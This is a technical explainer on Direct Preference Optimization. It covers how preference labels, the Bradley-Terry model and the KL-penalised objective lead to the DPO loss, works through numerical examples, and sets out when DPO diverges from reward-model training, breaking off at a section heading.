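# Direct Preference Optimization and Graded Preference Labels

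## Preference labels, reward models and the objective they serve

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant that responds as people want. RLHF first trains a second network to score responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips the second network and adjusts the language model directly on the judged pairs. DPO became popular, and according to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, developers used it or a variant of it for models including Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B.

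DPO trains on pairs of responses labelled only with which one the annotator preferred. Annotators often record more, such as whether the preferred response was slightly or significantly better, or a score out of five for each response. The standard DPO loss cannot use this extra information. To see how it could, it helps to start with the older procedure, which trains a reward model, because DPO keeps that procedure's goal and its assumption about how people choose.

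### The language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of those step-by-step probabilities. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it, for a prompt x and a response y of m tokens, in this way:

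π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response with three tokens of probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Real responses are much longer, so their probabilities are much smaller. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Practitioners therefore work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The three-token response has a log-probability of −4.6, and the hundred-token response has one of −69.3. Adding to a log-probability multiplies the probability, so if training raises a response's log-probability by 2, the model becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely to produce it.

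The symbol π stands for *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. In *Training Overview*, Lambert explains that for language models, the prompt is the situation and the complete response is a single action, so the reward applies to the whole response rather than to individual tokens. The policy is therefore the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

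A pre-trained model has learned to continue documents, which isn't quite the same as answering questions, so developers usually train it further with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log π(y | x) over these examples. This teaches the model to imitate the demonstrated responses by making them more probable. Demonstrations typically cost more to obtain than comparisons, as Zeng and colleagues point out, and models that stop at supervised fine-tuning tend to perform worse than models that go on to learn from preferences. Part of the reason, on their account, is that a learned reward can lead the model to better responses than those demonstrated.

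One copy of the fine-tuned model continues training from here, while another stays frozen as a record of the starting point. The frozen copy is called the *reference policy*, written π_ref.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The procedure that DPO replaces begins by collecting comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. This approach is attractive largely because judging responses is easier than writing them. But the judgement is relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong.

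Turning picks into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, starts from its oldest form. Each item has some positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's share of their combined strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three times in four. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative. The share becomes

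P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95.

Zeng and colleagues derive the same logistic formula by assuming that the judge perceives each response's reward plus a random error, so the better response sometimes loses. The formula follows exactly when the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve. With a reward gap of 1, the errors reverse the true order a little more than a quarter of the time.

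The formula contains only the difference between the two scores. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

The *reward model* is a network that supplies the scores. Developers usually build it from the supervised fine-tuned model, by adding a small layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and puts out one number. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the parameters under which the recorded choices were most probable. For a single pair, the quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood

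loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. The loss is 0.05 if the preferred response is 3 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred response is 1 point lower. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the recorded direction, strongly when the model has the order wrong and less and less once it is right. If annotators disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap. For example, if 73 people in 100 preferred A and 27 preferred B, it is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than B.

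### Reward minus a penalty for drift

The second stage uses the reward model to train the policy. Maximising average reward alone is risky because the reward model was trained only on responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, and its scores mean little for very different text. A policy that moves far enough from its starting point can produce worthless responses that score highly. Lambert's *Regularization* lists examples of this over-optimisation: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in an absurd answer. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

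The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy. The objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that the policy itself produces. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In words: draw a response from the current policy, ask how much more probable it is under the current policy than under the reference policy, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over many draws. As a formula, for one prompt,

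KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

with the sum running over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In a simple example of the trade-off, a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The table compares keeping these probabilities with a moderate and a large shift towards the good response.

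| Probability of the good response | Average reward | KL from the reference | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

With β at 0.1, the large shift is the best of the three. With β at 1, the moderate shift beats it, because the penalty for the extra distance outweighs the extra reward. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point to gain reward.

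KL divergence isn't a true distance, though people often call it one, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. In the last row of the table, it is 0.37 from policy to reference and would be 0.51 with the two swapped. Lambert calls the direction used in the objective "reverse" KL, while Zeng and colleagues call it "forward", but the formula is the same. Implementations can't sum over every possible response of a real language model, so they sample responses from the policy and average the difference between the two log-probabilities.

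Optimising this objective is difficult because a response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a developer can't directly differentiate the reward with respect to the model's parameters, as in ordinary supervised training. Developers usually use reinforcement learning instead, most often an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, the software subtracts the penalty, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher resulting scores. The cycle then repeats with new responses. PPO also needs a critic network to estimate the expected reward, so a training run involves four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

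InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example of RLHF. Lambert describes three training stages: supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, training a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Recipes now have many more stages, and by 2026 some developers train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one. But the KL penalty remains the most popular safeguard of its kind, and Lambert finds it in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

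DPO aims at the same objective, reward minus β times KL, and keeps the Bradley-Terry model. It removes the separate reward model and the cycle of sampling and scoring, and applies its loss directly to the policy on a fixed set of judged pairs.

### What a label can record

A judgement can take forms other than a simple win for one response, which is the form we have assumed so far. An example from Zeng and colleagues illustrates the alternatives. A student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A suggests acknowledging the delay politely and offers a short draft with an apology and a new deadline. Response B begins "Just say you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it. An annotator could record any of the following.

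- A win: A is better than B. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, and nothing else.
- A tie. It would be an odd verdict on this pair, but a natural one if B were a second polite draft. The Bradley-Terry formula splits the whole probability between "A wins" and "B wins" and leaves none for a tie.
- A grade: A is significantly better than B. Write k for the grade on a three-step scale, with 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for significantly better. Here k = 3.
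- A numerical score for each response, say 5 out of 5 for A and 2 out of 5 for B. The difference, 3, is the rating gap.

Actual scales vary. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that has no middle option and so doesn't allow ties. Some services collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, without comparing it to another.

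Annotators produce a preference grade of 3 and a rating gap of 3 in different ways. They assign the grade by comparing the two responses directly. The gap is the difference between two scores, each given by judging one response against a general standard, and one person's 4 may be another's 3. The two kinds of label can differ even within a single dataset. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both on the same pairs. In 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one response, which the scores were too coarse to capture.

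Developers have often collected graded labels and then discarded most of the detail. Lambert notes that early work with the eight-point scale reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model. Standard DPO requires the same reduction, because its loss takes one preferred response and one rejected response. Lambert also notes that the loss gives every pair equal weight, so a polite draft that is much better than a rude one counts the same as a polite draft that is slightly better than another polite one. If the annotator has also recorded a tie, a 3, or a 5 and a 2, it is unclear where in the loss that information should go.

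## How DPO turns the reward model into a loss on the policy

RLHF searches for a good policy by repeated sampling and scoring, but the policy that maximises reward minus β times KL has an exact formula, known before DPO. The formula gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to find the reward for which a given policy is best, which let them fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

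### The best policy for a given reward

Fix a prompt x and a reward function r. Both parts of the objective are averages over responses drawn from the policy, so they combine into one average, which the best policy makes as large as possible:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise:

average of [ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

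Since r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), it can move inside the logarithm:

average of log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The bottom of the fraction is the reference probability of a response, scaled up or down according to its reward. These scaled values don't generally add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Their sum over all possible responses is the *partition function*,

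Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing each value by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, so changing π does not affect it. The KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states that this result requires β to be positive, Z(x) to be finite, and the reference policy to give every response under consideration a positive probability.

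The earlier prompt has one good and one bad response, with rewards of 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of one half each. At β = 1, the scaled values are 0.5 × e = 1.359 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so Z is 1.859 and the best policy gives the good response a probability of 0.731. At β = 0.1, the reward in the exponent is multiplied by ten, and the best policy gives the bad response a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

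Z is hard to compute for a real language model because it is a sum over every possible response. Sampling doesn't help much, since rare responses with very high rewards dominate the sum. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1.

### From the formula to the loss

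The formula for π* can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The part with the ratio is the *implicit reward*. It is positive if the response is more probable under the policy than under the reference policy, and negative if it is less probable. The other part contains Z and depends only on the prompt. In the two-response example at β = 1, the implicit rewards are log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.62. The part with Z is log 1.859 = 0.62, and adding it to each implicit reward gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

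The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Write y_w for the preferred response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). Substituting the expression for the reward gives

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( [β log(π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) + β log Z(x)] )

The same β log Z(x) appears in both brackets, so it cancels, which removes the intractable sum. In the example, the implicit rewards differ by 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, as the original rewards do.

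Nobody has π*, of course, since finding it is the purpose of the exercise. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and fits the policy's parameters by maximum likelihood, as with a reward model. The implicit reward gap for a pair is

s = β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

and the DPO loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(s)

averaged over the dataset. This is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores.

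Computing the DPO loss requires four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy. Since the reference policy is frozen, a developer can compute its two numbers for the whole dataset before training starts. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory, because the reference model no longer has to be in memory alongside the policy.

### Why both responses must answer the same prompt

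Z(x) cancels only because both responses belong to the same prompt. Suppose a second prompt also has two possible responses with reference probabilities of one half, but both have reward 1. Favouring either response wouldn't increase the expected reward, so the best policy keeps the reference probabilities, and both implicit rewards are 0. The good response to the first prompt also has reward 1, but its implicit reward is 0.38. Comparing implicit rewards across the two prompts would show a gap of 0.38 between equally good responses, because implicit rewards leave out the prompt terms, which are 0.62 for the first prompt and 1 for the second. An implicit reward measures how good a response is relative to what the reference policy tends to produce for that prompt, so it can't rank responses to different prompts.

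Some developers have run into this problem with models that read images as well as text. To discourage a model from describing things that aren't in the picture, they train it on pairs in which the same response appears with two different images, only one of which it fits. The image is part of the prompt, so the two sides have different partition functions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* that this leaves a term β log(Z(m, x)/Z(m′, x)), where m and m′ are the images. Earlier methods omitted this term, which leaves an unknown offset in every pair. Deng and colleagues instead put both images into one prompt, add an instruction about which image to use, and compare two responses to that prompt, so the term cancels.

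When a rating covers a single response, there is no second response to cancel the prompt term. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that a method for such data has to learn this term explicitly. Matrenok and colleagues calculate it instead, by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. When rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z is always β(exp(1/β) − 1).

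### A reward model with the policy's parameters

Lambert says that DPO learns a reward model at its core, and that describing it as training without one is a common misunderstanding. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method as folding the solution of the KL-penalised problem into the likelihood of the preferences. A reward is still fitted to the comparisons, but its parameters are the policy's own, so fitting the reward also changes the policy. With a separate reward model, a response's score can rise while the policy stays the same. Under DPO, the score is β times a log-ratio, so it can rise only if the response becomes more probable under the policy.

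RLHF's second stage is then unnecessary, because every policy is already the best one for its own implicit reward. Substituting r = β log(π/π_ref) into the formula for the best policy turns the exponential into π/π_ref. Multiplying by π_ref gives π, which sums to 1, so Z = 1 and the formula returns π. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states this result as a lemma.

The identity holds after one training step, and it would hold for a policy trained on mislabelled pairs, so it is no evidence that the policy is good. How good the policy is depends on how well the implicit reward matches what people prefer. The implicit reward also changes whenever the parameters do, so, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes, the identity doesn't mean that training maximises some fixed reward.

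### Which rewards a policy can represent

Writing the reward as a log-ratio limits the values it can take, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, but it doesn't limit the preferences it can predict. In the two-response example at β = 1, implicit rewards of 1 and 0 are impossible because the probabilities would have to be 1.36 and 0.5. Implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62 are possible and predict the same choices.

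Rafailov and colleagues make this precise by sorting reward functions into *equivalence classes*. Two rewards belong to the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Rewards in the same class give identical Bradley-Terry probabilities and have the same best policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both Z and every term π_ref exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. It therefore doesn't matter for RLHF which member of a class the developer finds.

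Theorem 1 in the DPO paper states that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, then every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from an arbitrary reward r in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class. By the rearranged formula, the result equals β log(π*/π_ref), where π* is the best policy for r.

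Each class has only one such member. If there were two, with policies π and π′, then π′ would equal π × exp(f(x)/β). Summing over all responses gives 1 on the left and exp(f(x)/β) on the right, so f(x) must be 0 and the two rewards are the same. DPO can therefore represent any pattern of Bradley-Terry preferences, and it also fixes the absolute level of the reward, which comparisons don't determine. The argument extends to the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

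The proof lets the policy assign any probabilities to whole responses, whereas a language model produces one token at a time. This difference alone doesn't invalidate the proof, because any distribution over whole responses can be written as a product of token probabilities. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) builds in token-by-token generation from the start. It proves a counterpart of the theorem for a version of Bradley-Terry that compares responses prefix by prefix. The resulting loss differs from DPO's and has a separate −log σ term for each position.

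A more serious limit is that a real network has finitely many parameters and may be unable to represent the policy the theorem calls for. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO then finds the representable reward whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that were compared more often.

### The gradient and its weight

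The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy. The derivative of σ(s) is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), so the derivative of −log σ(s) with respect to s is −(1 − σ(s)), which equals −σ(−s). The reference log-probabilities inside s are constants, so only the policy's own terms contribute further:

gradient = −β × σ(−s) × [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

Here ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, which pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up relative to that of the rejected one. (The appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two responses in this calculation. The main text has the right signs.)

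The weight σ(−s) is the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit rewards, so it shrinks as the preferred response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected response's.

| Implicit reward gap s | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
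| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The reference policy also enters the gradient only through the weight. If the weight were constant, the reference policy would play no part in training, and nothing would reduce the push on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues tried a similar, older method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarisation, the resulting model produced long runs of the word "when".

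Training normally starts with the policy as a copy of the reference policy, so both log-ratios are 0. For every pair, s is then 0, the loss is 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two log-probabilities is −β/2. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked this on a 4-billion-parameter model, using four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01. The average size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%.

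β therefore affects the size of the training steps as well as the penalty for drift. On the usual reading, a smaller β should let the policy move further from the reference policy. But in Kruzhilov's runs, which used plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the policy barely moved at the smallest β. It moved furthest at β = 0.002, with a KL of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01. Optimisers that adapt their step size, such as AdamW, hide part of this effect. Kruzhilov also shows that the β in the loss equals the KL coefficient only if the random errors in people's judgements have the standard size that Bradley-Terry assumes. In general, β is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of those errors.

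### One pair, worked through

Suppose that training is under way with β = 0.1, and one pair has the following log-probabilities.

| | Under the policy | Under the reference policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −50 | −52 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected response | −61 | −58 | −3 | −0.3 |

The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to produce the preferred response and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit reward gap is s = 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, so the probability of the recorded choice under the implicit rewards is σ(0.5) = 0.622. The loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378.

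If the next step raised the preferred response's log-probability from −50 to −49 and left the other response's unchanged, s would rise to 0.6 and the loss would fall by 0.037, to 0.437. This is close to the fall of 0.038 predicted from the gradient (β times the weight).

The policy's two log-probabilities differ by 11 and the reference policy's differ by 6, so only the additional 5 counts towards s. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that without this correction, the loss could favour responses simply because the original model already assigned them high probability.

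The value of s would also be 0.5 if the policy's log-probabilities were −60 and −71. The log-ratios would then be −8 and −13, and the preferred response would be about 3,000 times less likely than under the reference policy. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) connects the loss's failure to distinguish these cases to the cancellation of Z, which leaves no term in the loss to constrain the overall level of the probabilities. The annotator's grade does not affect any of these numbers either.

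### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The sentiment task was the most controlled. GPT-2-large received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six possible pairs, which gave 150,000 comparisons. Because the true reward was known, they could plot the reward each method reached against its KL from the reference policy. Over 22 training runs with various settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL. It also beat versions of PPO that used the classifier itself as their reward.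 Both methods pursue the same objective, so the difference must come from how well each one optimises it, at least with the PPO implementations and settings the team tried.

For summarisation, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. PPO's win rate fell much more at higher temperatures. The researchers had hardly tuned β, which they set to 0.5 here instead of their default of 0.1.

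They also tested both models on news articles, a kind of text neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did in 26%.

GPT-4 tended to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team asked it to consider conciseness too, and ran a study with human judges to check whether relying on it was justified. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual people on 67% of these judgements, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

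The dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. No suitable fine-tuned model was available for the reference policy, so the team made one by training Pythia on the preferred responses alone. In GPT-4's evaluations, DPO was the only computationally practical method that improved on the dataset's preferred responses. It performed about as well as or better than sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

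This part of the evidence is weaker for PPO, because the only PPO model in the comparison was one that others had released, and the team couldn't get it to outperform the untuned Pythia. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for what PPO could achieve.

Other researchers were also looking for ways to avoid reinforcement learning around this time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these methods. One of them, SLiC-HF, penalises the policy unless the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by at least a fixed margin, and adds a term that trains the policy to imitate good responses. Its loss contains no reference policy. Lambert regards it as the first modern method of this type, though it never caught on.

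DPO took some months to spread, partly because people had to discover that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first popular model to use it. Several later comparisons, including some that used the same training data for both methods, found that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO. Lambert thinks the choice between DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

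## When DPO matches reward-model training and when it does not

DPO and RLHF have the same objective and fit the comparisons with the same loss, so they produce the same policy if four premises hold.

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with finite reward gaps.
- The network can represent the best policy for the true reward.
- The comparisons cover the responses that the policy might come to produce.
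- Training brings the loss all the way down to its minimum.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version of this result. DPO and RLHF end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, the network can represent the best policy, and both methods optimise exactly. Developers usually build both networks from the same fine-tuned model, which makes the condition on rewards easier to meet. Yet most experiments since 2023 have found that RLHF does better, and a failure of any of these conditions could contribute to the difference.

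### Annotators who disagree in a circle

Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a cycle of preferences. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three annotators produce a cycle even though each one is consistent. From best to worst, the first ranks three answers 3, 1, 2, the second 2, 3, 1, and the third 1, 2, 3. Two of the three annotators then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. If the dataset contains every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% preference for each pair when the annotators actually split two to one.

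With equal rewards, RLHF and DPO would both leave the policy where it started. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy for any preferences, as long as the Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. A cycle in the preferences therefore leads both methods to the same error.

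One alternative replaces the scores with a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Zeng and colleagues report that a method of this kind won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF-trained model on summarisation, but that it required solving a harder optimisation problem.

### When one response always wins

The finite-reward condition fails if every annotator prefers response A to response B. Bradley-Terry converts a win rate p into a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. The table shows the effect on the best policy when A and B are the only responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half.

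| Share of annotators who prefer A | Fitted reward gap | Probability of A at β = 1 | Probability of A at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

With β at 10, the penalty keeps the policy fairly close to the reference in every row but the last. In the last row, the gap is infinite and stays infinite when divided by β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences get closer to unanimous.

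The pair from the running example has s = 0.5 at β = 0.1. If 62 of 100 annotators chose the preferred response, this value fits the data and minimizes the loss. If all 100 chose it, the loss keeps falling as s grows. At s = 5, the two log-ratios differ by 50, so the policy's odds of producing the preferred response rather than the other are about 5 × 10²¹ times the reference policy's.

Small groups of annotators are often unanimous even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and a single annotator always produces a win rate of 0 or 1.

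Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses and three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. For each value of β, they ran training ten times, for 18,000 steps each. DPO put all the probability on a, no matter how large β was. Their remedy was IPO, a squared loss that is minimized at a finite gap. It kept the policy near the reference when β was large.

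The policy in this experiment had a separate parameter for each response, so nothing limited the gaps. A language model shares its parameters across all pairs, so disagreement on similar pairs should limit many of the gaps. An experiment with three responses can't show how strong this effect is in a large model.

A separate reward model has the same problem in principle, since its loss on a unanimous pair has no minimum either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models avoid the problem in practice because they underfit. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty only has to counteract a finite reward. DPO lacks this protection because it trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

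Training a separate reward model only partly prevents large policy drift. If reward-model training stops at a reward gap of 3, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has log-ratios that differ by 30. A DPO run that stops at s = 3 produces the same difference. With RLHF, however, a developer can use held-out comparisons to choose the size of the gap before training the policy. In DPO, a single stopping point determines both how closely the reward fits the labels and how far the policy drifts.

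### A policy that cannot express the best answer

When the network can't represent the policy that the derivation requires, DPO's result depends on which pairs annotators compared most often. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* contains a small example in which comparing some pairs more often than others moves the policy in the wrong direction.

Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third. Raising θ favours A over B, and lowering it does the opposite. C's implicit reward always lies halfway between those of A and B, so the policy can't represent the true rewards, where C's is the lowest.

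Suppose β = 1 and there are unlimited labels, all generated from the true rewards by the Bradley-Terry model. If nearly all the labels compare A with C, DPO fits the true reward gap of 1 between them, which requires θ = 1. B is the best response, with a true reward 1 above A's, but θ = 1 gives it an implicit reward 2 below A's. The table shows the results for this and other mixtures of pairs, for both DPO and RLHF with the same one-parameter policy.

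| Training | θ | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average reward | Average reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | −0.5 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, mostly B against C | −2 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.0 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

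In the second row, training on correct labels makes the policy worse than the one it started from. RLHF can't do this if its reward model is accurate, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option and incurs no penalty. DPO does better with other mixtures, but the developer's choice of pairs always determines the result. The other premises hold here, since the labels follow Bradley-Terry, the loss is at its exact minimum, and the reference policy gives every response the same probability.

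A one-parameter policy is much simpler than a language model with billions of parameters. But even a language model has far more possible responses than parameters, so there must be some rewards it cannot represent. Whether those rewards matter for real preferences is an empirical question, and the paper's best evidence comes from AuxDPO, its proposed fix.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset, to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. In the example, adding 1.5 to both A and B allows θ = −0.5 to reproduce all three true gaps, so the mixture of pairs no longer affects the result. A penalty discourages additions that would change the RLHF solution. The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF policy holds when β is large. At β = 1 in the example, AuxDPO moves the policy only about halfway to the RLHF policy.

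The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. With training pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions, the scores were 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large gains over DPO fit the diagnosis but don't prove it, because giving every response its own adjustable number could also help by absorbing mislabelled pairs. That would improve DPO even if the network could represent everything.

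### Responses that the labels leave out

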